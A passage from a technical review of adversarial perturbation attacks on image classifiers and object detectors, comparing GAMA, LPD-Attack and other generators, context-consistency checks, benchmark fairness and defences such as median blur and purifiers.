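The computation for triples is modest. A picture with three labelled classes contains one triple, and a picture with five contains ten, so a program could quickly count every triple in 118,000 MS-COCO pictures. CLIP would have to encode each prompt only once, and the vectors for all 82,160 triples would take up about 170 megabytes. Choosing among so many prompts is harder, since a random draw of 16 would cover only 0.02% of them.

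*Generative attack in complex real-world scenarios*, published in *Pattern Recognition* in January 2026, argues that random sampling in existing uses of CLIP's text encoder introduces bias and restricts each scene to two categories. It introduces GACRS, which instead samples texts based on clusters of several objects to make the texts more diverse and relevant.

"Fork and knife", "fork and spoon" and "knife and spoon" describe almost the same scene, so a random sample containing all three is less varied than its size suggests. Sampling from different clusters could instead give the generator one text about a kitchen, one about a street and one about a farm. A cluster can also hold more than two classes, so a text could describe a table with a fork, a knife and a cup.

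The other new element in GACRS is curriculum learning, which means training on easy examples before hard ones. The generator might first learn to disrupt pictures of a single clear object, and later pictures of a crowded street with objects hidden behind one another. Curriculum learning changes the training pictures rather than the texts, and an attacker could use it without CLIP.

GACRS consistently beat existing attacks on the training domain, on other domains and on other tasks, but these results don't by themselves show which change was responsible. Isolating the effect of the clustered texts would require keeping the order of the pictures fixed and changing only the sampling. A test of the curriculum would have to train the generator on the same pictures equally often in random order, because a selection rule can also change how often each picture appears. Better sampling would also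 leave open the objection about unaligned features. Random vectors are diverse too, so they would again be the natural control.

### Concentrating the change with a saliency map

Soor and colleagues combine GAMA's dissimilar texts with SSAE, a generative attack that Lu and colleagues designed in 2021 for pictures with one main object. SSAE's generator produces a perturbation and a saliency map that weights each position in the picture. Multiplying the two concentrates the change in a few important places.

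The choice of text is simpler than GAMA's. The published algorithm searches the whole list of text vectors instead of a random sample, so each picture always has the same target. It then trains the generator with three losses:

- a contrastive loss like L_txt, which pulls the perturbed features towards the text vector and pushes them away from the clean features
- a norm loss, which keeps the overall size of the surrogate's features about the same
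- a Frobenius loss, which limits distortion and has a very small weight of 0.00001.

The contrastive loss compares only the directions of the vectors, with a margin of 0.5 instead of GAMA's 1. It therefore stops pushing the adversarial features away from the clean ones at a cosine similarity of 0.875, when they have turned by only 29 degrees (GAMA's margin allows 60). Because there is also no separate surrogate loss, only the text vector can turn the features further, and it again comes from a network trained separately from the one that extracts them.

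Soor and colleagues tested the attack on two single-object datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). The victim model was always the surrogate. The table gives accuracy and structural similarity (SSIM) for DenseNet-121. An attacker wants low accuracy and an SSIM close to 1.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 SSIM | Imagenette accuracy | Imagenette SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
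| none | 95.6 | – | 86.3 | – |
| FGSM | 42.4 | 0.96 | 22.5 | 0.88 |
| PGD | 28.0 | 1.00 | 78.4 | 1.00 |
| SSAE | 7.1 | 0.97 | 14.8 | 0.97 |
| GAMA | 48.4 | 0.74 | 42.1 | 0.71 |
| Soor and colleagues | 34.3 | 0.92 | 35.5 | 0.96 |

Soor and colleagues point out that the new attack beat GAMA on both measures. But SSAE, which has no text guidance, beat the new attack by a wide margin and changed the pictures less. With ResNet-18 as the victim, SSAE lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 8.2%, while the new attack lowered it to 40.2%. On these datasets, an attacker would do better with unmodified SSAE. The early stop in the contrastive loss might explain part of the difference, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

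The per-image results suggest that the attacks didn't run under comparable conditions. PGD left Imagenette accuracy at 78.4% even with full access to the victim model, whereas the similar I-FGSM attack normally fools its own surrogate almost every time. PGD's SSIM of 1.00 indicates that it barely changed the images. The new attack had a much looser limit, since the experimental settings cap it at 0.2 rather than the 0.1 mentioned earlier.

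On VOC scenes, Soor and colleagues compared their attack with GAMA on six multi-label classifiers. The averages below are overlap scores.

| Surrogate | GAMA | Soor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 32.7 | 36.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 37.5 | 32.5 |
| DenseNet-169 | 49.2 | 54.7 |

The paper's claim that its attack was better in almost all cases holds against GAP, CDA and BIA, but GAMA was stronger in 12 of the 18 pairings of surrogate and victim. The new attack's clearest success was with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, where it lowered the VGG-16 victim's score to 19.6, compared with 33.4 for GAMA.

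Soor and colleagues also report that their VOC pictures stayed closer to the originals than GAMA's, but they give no SSIM figures for VOC and did not test SSAE on it. The text guidance made the attack weaker on pictures with one object. Training SSAE against the same multi-label classifiers would show whether the guidance helps on scenes with several objects.

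## Object detectors and checks on whether objects belong together

Object detectors are a useful test for generators trained against classifiers because they perform a different task on the same kind of scene. They output a list of objects with boxes and confidence scores, which a defender can also check for signs of an attack, such as objects that never appear together in real photographs.

### How detectors differ as victims

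Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, distinguish three attacks on a detector. A misclassification attack changes an object's label, a hiding attack removes an object from the detector's output, and an appearing attack adds one that isn't there. Each applies to a single object rather than a whole class. If a photograph shows two bicycles and an attack hides one, a classifier's "bicycle" label would still be correct, but the detector would miss a bicycle. An attack can also succeed by shifting a box until it overlaps the real object too little to count as a correct detection.

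A detector's output for one object can depend on the rest of the picture. This is clearest in DETR, a transformer-based detector whose encoder updates the features at each position with a weighted mix of features from every position. The features used to recognise a bicycle can therefore include information about its rider. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) attacks these weights directly, for example by pushing them towards equal values at positions on detected objects. With a budget of 8 and full access to the model, the attack lowered DETR's mean average precision on MS-COCO from 42.1 to 0.97, about a quarter of its score under the strongest earlier attack. The DINO detector (unrelated to the vision transformer of the same name) mixes features from only a few sampled positions, and its score fell from 56.8 to 1.44.

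These detectors evidently can't work without properly combining information from different positions in the image, but the experiment doesn't isolate the role of relationships between objects. The perturbation also changes the features that enter the encoder, and many of the positions being combined lie on the same object or on the background.

### Generators trained on classifiers, tested on detectors

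Aich and colleagues tested their generators on four MS-COCO detectors, two convolutional (Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet) and two transformers (DETR and Deformable DETR). The table gives mean average precision at a budget of 10, averaged over the four detectors. The clean average is 59.4 (0.594 on the paper's 0-to-1 scale).

| Training set | Surrogate | GAP | CDA | TAP | BIA | GAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
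| VOC | VGG-19 | 39.9 | 24.4 | 32.9 | 29.9 | 17.0 |
| VOC | ResNet-152 | 38.0 | 27.9 | 34.6 | 26.4 | 12.1 |
| MS-COCO | VGG-19 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 11.3 | 22.3 | 18.7 |
| MS-COCO | ResNet-152 | 13.4 | 28.3 | 13.2 | 12.9 | 11.7 |
| MS-COCO | DenseNet-169 | 24.5 | 27.7 | 15.2 | 22.5 | 5.6 |

The results resemble those for classifiers. GAMA led by 7 and 14 points after training on VOC. After training on MS-COCO, it led clearly only with DenseNet-169. TAP was stronger than GAMA with VGG-19, and with ResNet-152 every attack except CDA finished within two points of GAMA.

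Detectors resisted GAMA no better than classifiers did, although Aich and colleagues describe them as a difficult target. Trained on VOC against ResNet-152, GAMA removed 80% of the detectors' average precision, 70% of the ImageNet classifiers' accuracy and 58% of the MS-COCO classifiers' overlap score. The three measures differ, and average precision may be easier to lower because it depends on correct boxes, correct labels and a good ranking of detections.

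In all 25 combinations of attack, surrogate and training set, both transformers lost a larger share of their clean score than either convolutional detector. The same generator lowered DETR from 60.7 to 8.0 and Faster R-CNN from 58.2 to 17.2. This is surprising because Jayasundara and colleagues report that attacks designed for convolutional detectors transfer poorly to transformers. Those attacks typically target components that DETR lacks, such as the step that proposes regions. The generators were instead trained to disrupt classifiers, and a detector's backbone, the part that extracts image features, is usually a network of the same kind. The standard versions of DETR and Deformable DETR have a ResNet-50 backbone.

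Further experiments also suggest that the backbone affects how well an attack transfers. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) computed per-image attacks on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, using street scenes and a budget of 16. The attacks lowered the score of a RetinaNet with the same backbone from 28.7 to 2.2, but that of another Faster R-CNN, with a transformer backbone, only from 31.8 to 17.0.

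Attacks made for one detector often do little to another. In *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025), the per-image attack PGD reduced a ResNet-based detector's score from 33.5 to 0.02 at a budget of 16, but reduced a MobileNet-based detector's only from 53.7 to 45.0. Visible patches also transfer unevenly. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports that patches made for YOLO detectors succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 4% to 30% of cases, while patches made for Deformable DETR succeeded against YOLO detectors in about 74%.

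*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested patches made for classifiers, which is closer to the GAMA experiment. The patches alone lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 36.9 to 33.6, and patches with added natural noise lowered it to 20.9. The comparison does not include noise alone, so most of the further drop may be due to ordinary loss of image quality. GAMA's result on detectors is therefore strong for an attack that never used a detector in training.

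### Flagging objects that don't belong together

A context check depends on what a detector reports. The scores above don't show what the detectors reported under attack, because average precision falls whether an attack hides objects, relabels them or adds false ones.

The simplest check uses a co-occurrence matrix. The victim's software looks up every pair of labels in the detector's output and flags the picture if any pair never appeared together in the training images. Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, illustrate this with a street scene containing a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign, in which the attacker wants the crosswalk to become a boat. A matrix for their example could look like this:

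| | person | crosswalk | stop sign | boat | water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **person** | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **crosswalk** | 1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **stop sign** | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| **boat** | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **water** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

The check would treat possible outputs as follows:

| Reported objects | Pair with a 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| person, crosswalk, stop sign | none | passes |
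| person, boat, stop sign | boat and stop sign | flagged |
| person, boat, water | none | passes |
| person, boat | none | passes |
| person | none | passes |

Changing only the crosswalk's label exposes the attack, because the new label doesn't belong with the stop sign. The attacker can avoid this by also changing the stop sign's label to water, or by hiding the stop sign from the detector. The check looks for pairs of labels that don't belong together. Removing labels from a plausible list never creates a new pair, so the check can't catch an attack that only hides objects.

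The check is also weak on images with few classes. Yin and colleagues give an average of 1.4 classes per VOC image, so most images have only one. If an attack on a multi-label classifier replaces that one label with another, there is no pair of labels to check.

Because the matrix records only pairs, it can also accept a combination that no training picture contains. For example, a person, a boat and water pass together if each pair appeared in some training picture. Cai and colleagues allow for a stricter version that accepts a pair only if it appeared more than a set number of times, which catches more attacks but also flags more genuine photographs of unusual scenes.

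### A language model as the check

Yin and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no table with a language model. Their software turns a detector's output into a kind of sentence in which each word gives an object's class and its position on a 3-by-3 grid. The model learned from correctly labelled scenes to predict a missing word from the others. To check a picture, the software hides each word in turn and records the model's confidence in that word. The picture's score is the lowest of these values.

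If the values were 0.6 for the person, 0.01 for the boat and 0.02 for the stop sign, the picture would score 0.01 and the software would probably flag it. Because the check uses only the detector's output, a defender can add it to almost any detector without retraining the detector.

They tested the check on scenes with more than one object, using I-FGSM attacks with a budget of 10 and full access to the detector. The results are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), which give the probability that the check rates a randomly chosen attacked picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SCEME is an earlier context check by some of the same authors that uses the internal features of Faster R-CNN. Feature squeezing ignores context and compares the predictions before and after simplifying the picture's colours and smoothing it.

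| Dataset and detector | Check | Wrong label | Hidden object | Added object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | language model | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | SCEME | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | feature squeezing | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| VOC, YOLO | language model | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| VOC, YOLO | feature squeezing | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| MS-COCO, Faster R-CNN | language model | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
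| MS-COCO, Faster R-CNN | feature squeezing | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| MS-COCO, YOLO | language model | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| MS-COCO, YOLO | feature squeezing | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The language model was good at detecting wrong labels and added labels, but on MS-COCO it was barely better than chance at detecting hidden objects. Yin and colleagues explain that MS-COCO pictures contain 7.7 objects on average, so the scene usually still makes sense without one of them. They say context checks had the advantage in every case except hidden objects on MS-COCO, but feature squeezing was also slightly better for hidden objects on VOC with YOLO.

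The check also missed plausible swaps, such as a bus misidentified as a car. Yin and colleagues argue that such errors do less harm, since a self-driving car would avoid a car as well as a bus. That argument doesn't cover attacks that hide objects, and missing a pedestrian is among the most dangerous errors a driving system can make.

A check with an AUC of 0.88 can still raise many false alarms. Suppose that at one threshold it catches 80% of attacks and flags 20% of clean pictures, which is compatible with that AUC. Among 10,000 clean pictures and 10 attacked ones, it would raise 8 correct alarms and 2,000 false ones.

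### Attacks that keep the false scene plausible

An attacker who expects a context check can plan a whole false scene. Overlapping teams at Riverside developed both this kind of attack and the checks it is meant to evade. In *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, Cai, Xie and colleagues (2022) began by attacking detectors that had no explicit context check. They reasoned that detectors use context anyway, so a false label should be easier to produce when the surrounding objects fit it.

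In one example, the attacker wants the victim detector to label a bird as a table. The software first attacks the bird alone and tests the picture on the victim. If that fails, it adds a helper object, such as a second bird to be labeled as a chair. Later it may also add a chair where there was no object. It chooses helper labels that often occur with the target label, and places added objects at typical distances and sizes. It stops when the victim detects the table or after five helpers.

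Cai and colleagues used 500 pictures from VOC and 500 from MS-COCO, each with two to six objects. They computed the perturbations on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together and tested them on six other detectors, including DETR and Deformable DETR. An attack succeeded if the victim detector output the target label in roughly the right place. The table gives average success rates in percent on those six detectors.

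| Dataset | Budget | Target object only | Random helpers | Plausible helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 10 | 17.6 | 26.7 | 29.2 |
| VOC | 20 | 28.9 | 40.3 | 45.7 |
| MS-COCO | 10 | 10.5 | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| MS-COCO | 20 | 18.6 | 27.9 | 30.4 |

Plausible helpers raised the success rate by 7 to 17 percentage points, but random helpers produced between half and four fifths of that gain. Random helpers may work partly because they give the attacker extra attempts, since the attacker tries again after each failure and counts a success if any attempt works. Context contributed about 3 to 5 points.

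A later attack suggests that planning the context isn't the best way to fool a detector that doesn't check whether objects belong together. In *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, Cai, Tan and Asif (2023) found that YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, so it dominated when an attack simply added the two. Their attack rebalances the losses for each picture and doesn't plan the context. At a budget of 10 on VOC, it succeeded 27.9% of the time against five unseen detectors with one attempt, while the context-aware attack succeeded 27.2% of the time with several. Adjusting the balance over five queries raised the new attack's success rate to 48.7%.

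An attack plan helps much more when the victim detector checks whether objects belong together. In Cai and colleagues' zero-query attack, the attacker gets one attempt, which succeeds only if it produces the target label and passes the co-occurrence check. The attack changes several objects at once. A refined version also uses a table of how often the attack can turn each class into each other class on the surrogate model, and picks the plausible labels that are easiest to produce.

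The next table gives success rates with the check on, at a budget of 10. Faster R-CNN was the surrogate, and the other detectors were RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox.

| Attack | Attempts | VOC: surrogate | VOC: others | MS-COCO: surrogate | MS-COCO: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 1 | 30.4 | 15.7 | 39.6 | 14.1 |
| Plausible labels | 1 | 65.2 | 23.0 | 52.0 | 17.2 |
| Plausible and easy labels | 1 | 70.6 | 26.3 | 58.2 | 19.4 |
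| Plausible helpers, one at a time | up to 6 | 85.2 | 40.7 | 71.4 | 29.7 |

The check evidently stopped many of the random plans. Even with a budget of 50, attacks with random labels succeeded on only 34% of VOC pictures when the surrogate was the victim, compared with 93% for the best planned attack. The check mattered less on unseen detectors, because most attacks failed to transfer to them.

As printed, the planning procedure makes sure that each new label can occur with the target label, but it doesn't compare the new labels with one another. If the target were "person" in the street example, the procedure could assign "boat" to one object and "stop sign" to another, and the check would flag the result.

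These experiments don't give the cost of the check to the attacker. Both papers tested the attack that adds helpers one at a time on VOC at a budget of 10, and it did better with the check on:

| Victim | No check, two surrogates | Check on, one surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 22.6 | 35.8 |
| Libra R-CNN | 20.4 | 40.2 |
| FoveaBox | 33.6 | 46.2 |

A check can only turn successful attacks into failures, so other changes must have outweighed its effect. For example, the later experiments also pushed any object overlapping the attacked one towards the target label. Measuring the check's effect would require counting successes on the same attacked pictures with and without it.

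The attacker in these tests also had the same co-occurrence matrix as the victim, which Cai and colleagues list as a limitation. The VOC and MS-COCO matrices are similar for their 20 shared classes, with an average correlation of 0.90 between matching rows. This doesn't guarantee that an attacker could use one matrix in place of the other, because common pairs such as a person and a car dominate the correlation, while the check depends on which rare pairs have a count of zero.

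### GAMA's context score

Aich and colleagues also evaluated GAMA against a context check, using multi-label classifiers. Their software records every pair of labels that the victim reports on the perturbed test pictures. The precision p is the share of these pairs that also occur in the true co-occurrence matrix. The context score is the harmonic mean of p and the misclassification rate m:

context score = 2pm / (p + m).

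The harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so an attack scores well only if it both causes errors and produces plausible pairs. When each surrogate was also the victim, GAMA had the highest score, averaged over the surrogates, on both VOC and MS-COCO. Aich and colleagues conclude that it is the best undetected attack.

The score doesn't support that conclusion, because it pools pairs over the whole test set. The matrices are binary, so a pair counts once however many pictures contain it. Suppose two attacks each leave exactly two labels on 1,000 pictures and have a misclassification rate of 0.8:

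| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Different plausible pairs | 9, in 90 pictures | 1, in 910 pictures |
| Different implausible pairs | 1, in 910 pictures | 9, in 90 pictures |
| Precision | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Context score | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Pictures that pass the check | 9% | 91% |

Attack A has by far the better context score, but the check would flag almost all of its pictures.

GAMA could also lead on context score without producing more plausible scenes, because the score rises with the misclassification rate. GAMA's average overlap score on its own surrogates was 23.8 on VOC, which corresponds to a misclassification rate of 0.76. With a precision of 0.8, that gives a context score of 0.78. A weaker attack with the same precision and a misclassification rate of 0.5 would score 0.62. The precision also includes true pairs from pictures that the attack failed to change.

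A simpler measure would be the share of pictures that are misclassified and pass the check. It would still need separate figures for pictures left with one label or none, since these always pass.

### Checks that compare two models

Newer work has moved away from checking whether objects plausibly belong together. A method that Chen and colleagues published in August 2026 compares a detector's output with that of an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object. Detections from the two models match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap enough, for example by 50%. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of the detector's objects that have a match and the same share for the second model. If the detector reports four objects, the second model reports five and three match, the shares are 0.75 and 0.6 and the score is 0.67.

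They tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 street scenes from the BDD100k dataset, using PGD with a budget of 16. The AUC was above 0.85 for every pair, above 0.95 for most and 0.999 at best. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Yin and colleagues, who used a smaller budget and different scenes. But the newer check has a clear advantage in principle, because it can catch a hidden pedestrian or a bus relabelled as a car whenever the second model still identifies the object correctly.

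This check can still detect an attack that transfers well between models. When the two models had similar architectures, the attack often damaged both, but the consistency score fell as low as 0 because their false detections differed. To evade the check, an attacker would have to make both models produce the same false scene. The tests computed perturbations against one model at a time, so they don't show how hard that would be for an attacker who targets both.

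Attackers still try to preserve the rest of a scene. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) hides one object from models that take both images and text, such as LLaVA, and aims to leave everything else unchanged. A co-occurrence check would be unlikely to detect this.

The tests of context checks by Yin et al., Cai et al. and Chen et al. all used per-image attacks, and GAMA's own test pooled its results, so it is unclear how often a generator's images would pass any of these checks. GAMA is trained to disrupt features rather than to produce a chosen scene, so nothing in its training pushes two models to predict the same wrong objects. Running its perturbed MS-COCO images through a detector and a segmentation model would give a first answer without any new training.

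## Comparing attacks fairly and testing defended models

Most scores for attacks trained on scenes come from the two papers that introduced LPD-Attack and GAMA. Five researchers worked on both papers, which use the same training images, the same three surrogate architectures and a budget of 10. The clean scores of their ImageNet victims differ by at most 0.01 points. Their scores for the older attacks should therefore be close too, but some differ by almost 40 points.

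### Different scores for the same attacks

The table gives the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers after attack. All the generators learned from VOC with ResNet-152 as the surrogate.

| Attack | VGG-16, LPD-Attack paper | VGG-16, GAMA paper | Six classifiers, LPD-Attack paper | Six classifiers, GAMA paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.15 | 70.15 | 73.83 | 73.83 |
| GAP | 69.19 | 34.04 | 73.05 | 50.08 |
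| CDA | 68.20 | 29.33 | 72.33 | 42.17 |
| TAP | 65.60 | 33.25 | 69.91 | 43.58 |
| BIA | – | 22.82 | – | 36.40 |
| LPD-Attack | 32.24 | – | 45.12 | – |
| GAMA | – | 16.43 | – | 22.44 |

In the LPD-Attack paper, Aich and colleagues report that their attack beats TAP by 25 points. Compared with the baseline results in the GAMA paper, LPD-Attack would be weaker than CDA on all six classifiers, and weaker than TAP and BIA on average. With MS-COCO and DenseNet-169, it would still beat TAP, but by 2 points instead of 15.

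Concluding that GAMA is much stronger than LPD-Attack would be just as unsafe. GAMA's average is 22.7 points lower, but GAP's averages in the two papers differ by 23.0 points, even though GAP is supposed to be the same attack in both.

LPD-Attack doesn't always outperform the baselines in its paper. The next table gives overlap scores on VOC when the surrogate model was also the victim.

| Surrogate and victim | GAP, LPD-Attack paper | GAP, GAMA paper | CDA, LPD-Attack paper | CDA, GAMA paper |
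|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 45.3 | 20.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 58.8 | 72.3 | 58.6 | 47.2 |
| DenseNet-169 | 61.3 | 76.1 | 60.5 | 69.6 |

Both attacks did more damage in the LPD-Attack paper with DenseNet-169, but far more in the GAMA paper with VGG-19. Careless training of the baselines for one paper would not by itself explain this pattern.

### What the training settings can explain

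The supplements to the two papers list these settings:

| Setting | LPD-Attack paper | GAMA paper |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through VOC | 20 | 10 |
| Passes through MS-COCO | 20 | 5 |
| Pictures per update | 32 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Picture size | 224 by 224 | 224 by 224 |
| Normalisation before the generator | yes | not stated |
| Output clamped to between 0 and 1 | yes, for every attack | not stated |

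Too little training isn't the explanation. On VOC, the generators in the LPD-Attack and GAMA papers received the same number of updates, about 10,000, because one paper used twice as many passes but also twice as many pictures per update. On MS-COCO, the generators in the LPD-Attack paper received about 74,000 updates, twice as many as those in the GAMA paper. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because GAMA's scores varied by no more than about 5 points when Aich and colleagues repeated its training.

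That leaves the image processing and the code for the baselines. GAP's result on ImageNet suggests that something went wrong. GAP lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points, although Naseer and colleagues found that random noise with the same budget changed the predictions of ImageNet classifiers on 17% to 24% of images. Changing that many predictions would normally lower accuracy by several points, so this GAP generator was probably less harmful than noise.

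The clamp may have caused the similar scores on multi-label victims in the LPD-Attack paper, and it might also explain the weak baselines on ImageNet. If the software clamped normalised pictures during training, the clamping alone would have damaged the surrogate's predictions. GAP and CDA learn from those predictions, so their generators could have learned little that worked without the clamp. This is only a guess, but a researcher could check it by training GAP on VOC with and without the clamp, which takes about an hour per run, and testing both generators on the same ImageNet classifiers. GAMA's public code would be a natural starting point.

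### Copied baselines and an unclear budget

Soor and colleagues compared their saliency-map attack with GAP, CDA, BIA and GAMA on VOC. Almost all of their scores for these four attacks match those in the GAMA paper to two decimal places, so they evidently copied them from it. They also list VGG-16's clean score as 82.69, but in the GAMA paper that is the average of all six classifiers, and VGG-16 scored 82.51. They also swapped the column headings for the two DenseNets.

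Copying scores saves time and is fair if the new attack runs under the same conditions. GAMA's budget was 10. Soor and colleagues limit each change to 0.2 in their experimental settings and to 0.1 in their description of the generator, and they don't name the scale of the pixel values. The scale makes a large difference:

| Scale of the pixel values | Limit of 0.1 | Limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 25.5 | 51 |
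| −1 to 1 | 12.75 | 25.5 |
| normalised by ImageNet's standard deviation | about 6 | about 11.5 |

The most natural reading is that the limit of 0.2 applies to pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which would give the new attack about five times GAMA's budget. GAMA still won 12 of the 18 pairings on VOC, so its advantage at equal budgets would be larger than in the published scores. If the limit instead applies to normalised pictures, it would be close to GAMA's and the comparison would be roughly fair.

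On Imagenette, where PGD barely changed the pictures, the one-step attack FGSM left 8.9% accuracy with ResNet-18 as both surrogate and victim, while GAMA left 48.8% and the new attack 48.3%. Both generators were far weaker than a single gradient step, which is another warning sign about these results.

### A procedure for comparing attacks

In their 2026 benchmark of transfer attacks, Wang and colleagues point out that several studies test images stored as floating-point numbers, although a real attacker usually has to submit an ordinary image file. They recommend saving every adversarial image as PNG or JPEG before testing. PNG is better for the main comparison because it preserves the pixel values, while JPEG can weaken a perturbation or push it past the budget. The tester can then check the budget by subtracting the original image from the saved one and finding the largest change, which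 avoids confusion about scales.

Comparisons should include two controls. One is the unattacked picture after the same resizing, normalising and clamping as the attacked one, and the other is random noise with the full budget. Damage from the processing alone should not count towards an attack's success, and a generator that does no better than noise needs checking before anyone uses it as a baseline.

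If the designers of a new attack try several layers and learning rates for their own method, they should run the same search for the older attacks. For TAP and BIA, this means a new layer search for each multi-label surrogate. The search needs a separate model, because choosing the layer on the final victims would favour those two attacks. Reproducing one published result for each baseline first would also catch many coding errors.

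**Attacks can be compared more reliably if each generator is trained several times.** Aich and colleagues did this only for GAMA with VGG-19 on VOC. The standard deviation across runs was 2.2 points for the ResNet-152 victim and 1.0 for the average of six victims. If other attacks vary as much, a gap between two single runs needs to exceed about 6 points on ResNet-152, or 3 points on the average, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With five runs of each attack, those thresholds fall to about 3 and 1.5 points.

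A fair comparison should report results for every surrogate with every victim, because the choice of surrogate can decide which attack wins. When trained on MS-COCO, GAMA beat TAP by a wide margin with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate but lost to it with VGG-19. Comparing GAP, CDA, TAP, BIA, LPD-Attack and GAMA with three surrogates and five runs per pairing takes 90 training runs. That is about 90 hours on VOC and 900 on MS-COCO, not counting any layer search. A tester with one graphics card could finish the VOC part in under a week.

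**A fair comparison includes a strong per-image attack.** Wang and colleagues found that several newer per-image attacks were weaker than older ones their designers could have compared them with. On average, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM fooled the benchmark's 13 models and defences 36.3% and 39.9% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the older VMI-FGSM. A generator can also look impressive if it is compared only with I-FGSM. The table gives average success rates at a budget of 16.

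| Attack | Type | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | per-image | 27.7 |
| MI-FGSM | per-image | 38.3 |
| DSVA | generative | 58.5 |
| CDA | generative | 69.6 |
| TAP | generative | 75.1 |
| MEF | per-image | 77.5 |
| OPS | per-image | 91.2 |

TAP (2021) and CDA (2019) beat all five newer generative attacks in the benchmark, including DSVA, which Wu and colleagues trained against two vision transformers. The benchmark uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate unless otherwise stated.

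Wang and colleagues advise against directly comparing categories of attack, partly because an attacker can combine methods from different categories. That is good advice for judging whether a new generator design is an improvement, but someone testing whether any practical attack can fool a model should use the strongest attack available. For scenes with several objects, a per-image attack designed for single-label models needs a loss that covers every label.

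Attack comparisons should report the amount of computation used and the exact victim weights. Many strong per-image attacks compute gradients on many altered copies of each picture, so ten steps can require far more than ten passes through the surrogate. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting this computation alongside the success rate. They also recommend using the current weights for PyTorch's ResNets, which withstand attacks better because they were trained with stronger data augmentation. Results on the older weights may therefore overstate the danger to a ResNet downloaded today.

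### Blurring and purifying pictures

A defended model either cleans the picture before classifying it or has been trained to resist perturbations. Aich and colleagues tested two cleaning methods against GAMA and competing attacks. The simpler one, median blur, replaces each pixel value with the median of the 3-by-3 block around it.

Suppose a patch of sky has a brightness of 100 and an attack raises one pixel to 110. Eight of the nine values in the 3×3 block around that pixel are still 100, so median blur removes the change. But if the attack alternately raises and lowers the pixels by 10 in a chequered pattern, a block centred on a raised pixel contains five values of 110 and four of 90. The median is 110, and the pattern passes through the filter unchanged. Median blur removes isolated changes much better than repeated patterns, which generators often produce.

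The other method, NRP (Neural Representation Purifier), is a separate network meant to turn a perturbed image back into a clean one. The next table gives accuracy averaged over three ImageNet classifiers (VGG-16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121). The generators were trained on VOC with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, and the undefended averages come from the paper's main ImageNet results.

| Attack | No defence | Median blur | NRP |
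|---|---|---|---|
| none | 73.9 | 70.1 | 62.4 |
| GAP | 57.1 | 58.4 | 45.8 |
| CDA | 51.0 | 47.5 | 43.8 |
| TAP | 41.9 | 38.8 | 37.7 |
| BIA | 39.4 | 38.6 | 34.8 |
| GAMA | 28.7 | 37.0 | 26.1 |

Aich and colleagues conclude that GAMA is the strongest attack even on defended models. It has a clear lead with NRP, at 26.06% compared with 34.78% for BIA. With median blur its lead is only 1.5 points (37.04% compared with 38.58%), down from almost 11 without a defence, and on ResNet-152 both TAP and BIA beat it. GAMA was the only attack that the blur weakened much, which may mean that its perturbations depend more on fine detail than those of the other attacks.

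The results in the table reflect worse on the defences than on any of the attacks. The NRP purifier lowered the classifiers' accuracy by more than 11 points on clean pictures and also lowered it under every attack, so it would be better to leave it out. Median blur lowered accuracy on clean pictures by only about 4 points, but it also made the classifiers slightly less accurate under CDA, TAP and BIA.

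These tests assume that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. An attacker who does can put the same filter or purifier in front of the surrogate during training, so that the generator learns perturbations that survive it. A tester should test against such an attacker before relying on any cleaning method.

### Adversarial training and stronger defences

In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial images throughout training and teach the model to classify them correctly. Aich and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained this way on PGD images with a budget of 8. All the generative attacks were weak against it, even though they used a larger budget of 10. GAMA was only slightly better than the rest.

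The 2026 benchmark covers more defences, at a budget of 16. Besides adversarial training and NRP, it includes HGD, which is a denoising network, and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. It also includes DiffPure, which adds noise to the picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The table gives success rates in percent.

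| Attack | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
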